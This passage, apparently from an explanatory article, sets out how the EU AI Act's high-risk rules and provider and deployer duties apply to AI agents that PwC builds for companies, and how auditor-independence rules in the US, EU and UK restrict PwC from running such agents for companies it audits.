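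The 2027 date applies to uses the act lists, such as ranking job applicants, judging a person's creditworthiness, or acting as a safety component in the electricity supply. The 2028 date applies to AI in products that already fall under EU safety laws, including many medical devices. An agent that settles invoices is very unlikely to be high-risk. The complaint agent probably isn't high-risk either, unless it starts advising patients on treatment, which could make it a medical device.

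The act divides responsibility between the "provider", which develops a system or has it developed and puts its own name on it, and the "deployer", which uses it. A provider of a high-risk system must manage its risks, document it, test its accuracy and design it so people can oversee it. A deployer must follow the provider's instructions, assign competent people to supervise the system and keep its logs for at least six months. Breaking these rules can cost a company up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual revenue, whichever is higher.

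If PwC sells a German bank a credit agent under its own name, PwC is probably the provider. If the bank puts its own name on the agent, or substantially changes it, the bank can become the provider and take on the heavier duties. A change of use can also make an agent high-risk. If a company's personnel department starts using an agent that summarises customer emails to rank job applications, the company may become the provider of a high-risk system without having written any software. The contract between client and consultancy should state who the provider is and who has to approve new uses.

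### Why PwC can't run some systems for companies it audits

An auditor's opinion is useful to investors because the auditor has no stake in the result. If PwC ran the invoice agent for a company it audited, reporting a serious error in the agent's payments could expose PwC to a claim from the client.

Under US rules for listed companies, an auditor may not operate an audit client's information system, or design one that produces significant information for the financial statements, unless it is reasonable to conclude that the results won't be audited. The auditor also may not act as management, and an agent that approves payments under PwC's settings comes close to doing that. The EU bars auditors of listed companies, banks and insurers from designing or implementing those clients' financial technology systems. The UK goes further and lets auditors of such companies provide only services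 on a permitted list.

The complaint agent is less clear-cut. It handles quality records rather than accounts, but the number of serious complaints may affect how much money the company sets aside for recalls and lawsuits. PwC would have to examine this for each client, and the client's audit committee would normally have to approve the work before it starts.

In 2019, PwC's US firm paid the Securities and Exchange Commission more than $7.9 million to settle charges, including that it helped design and implement software for an audit client's financial reporting. The firm neither admitted nor denied the findings.

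US independence rules treat PwC's national firms as one, even though they are legally separate. If the Indian firm ran a payments agent for a company that the American firm audits, the American firm could lose its independence.

The rules also restrict an auditor's business relationships with the companies it audits. EY audits Amazon. If PwC did, it could hardly have made this agreement. KPMG audits Norfolk Southern, the group's one named client, so the problem doesn't arise there either.

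Companies that PwC doesn't audit should also think about their choice of auditor before hiring the group, because having it run their payments for three years effectively rules PwC out as their auditor for that time. Most large companies choose their auditor from four networks, so one that already has Deloitte or KPMG running other financial systems could have only one or two left to choose from.
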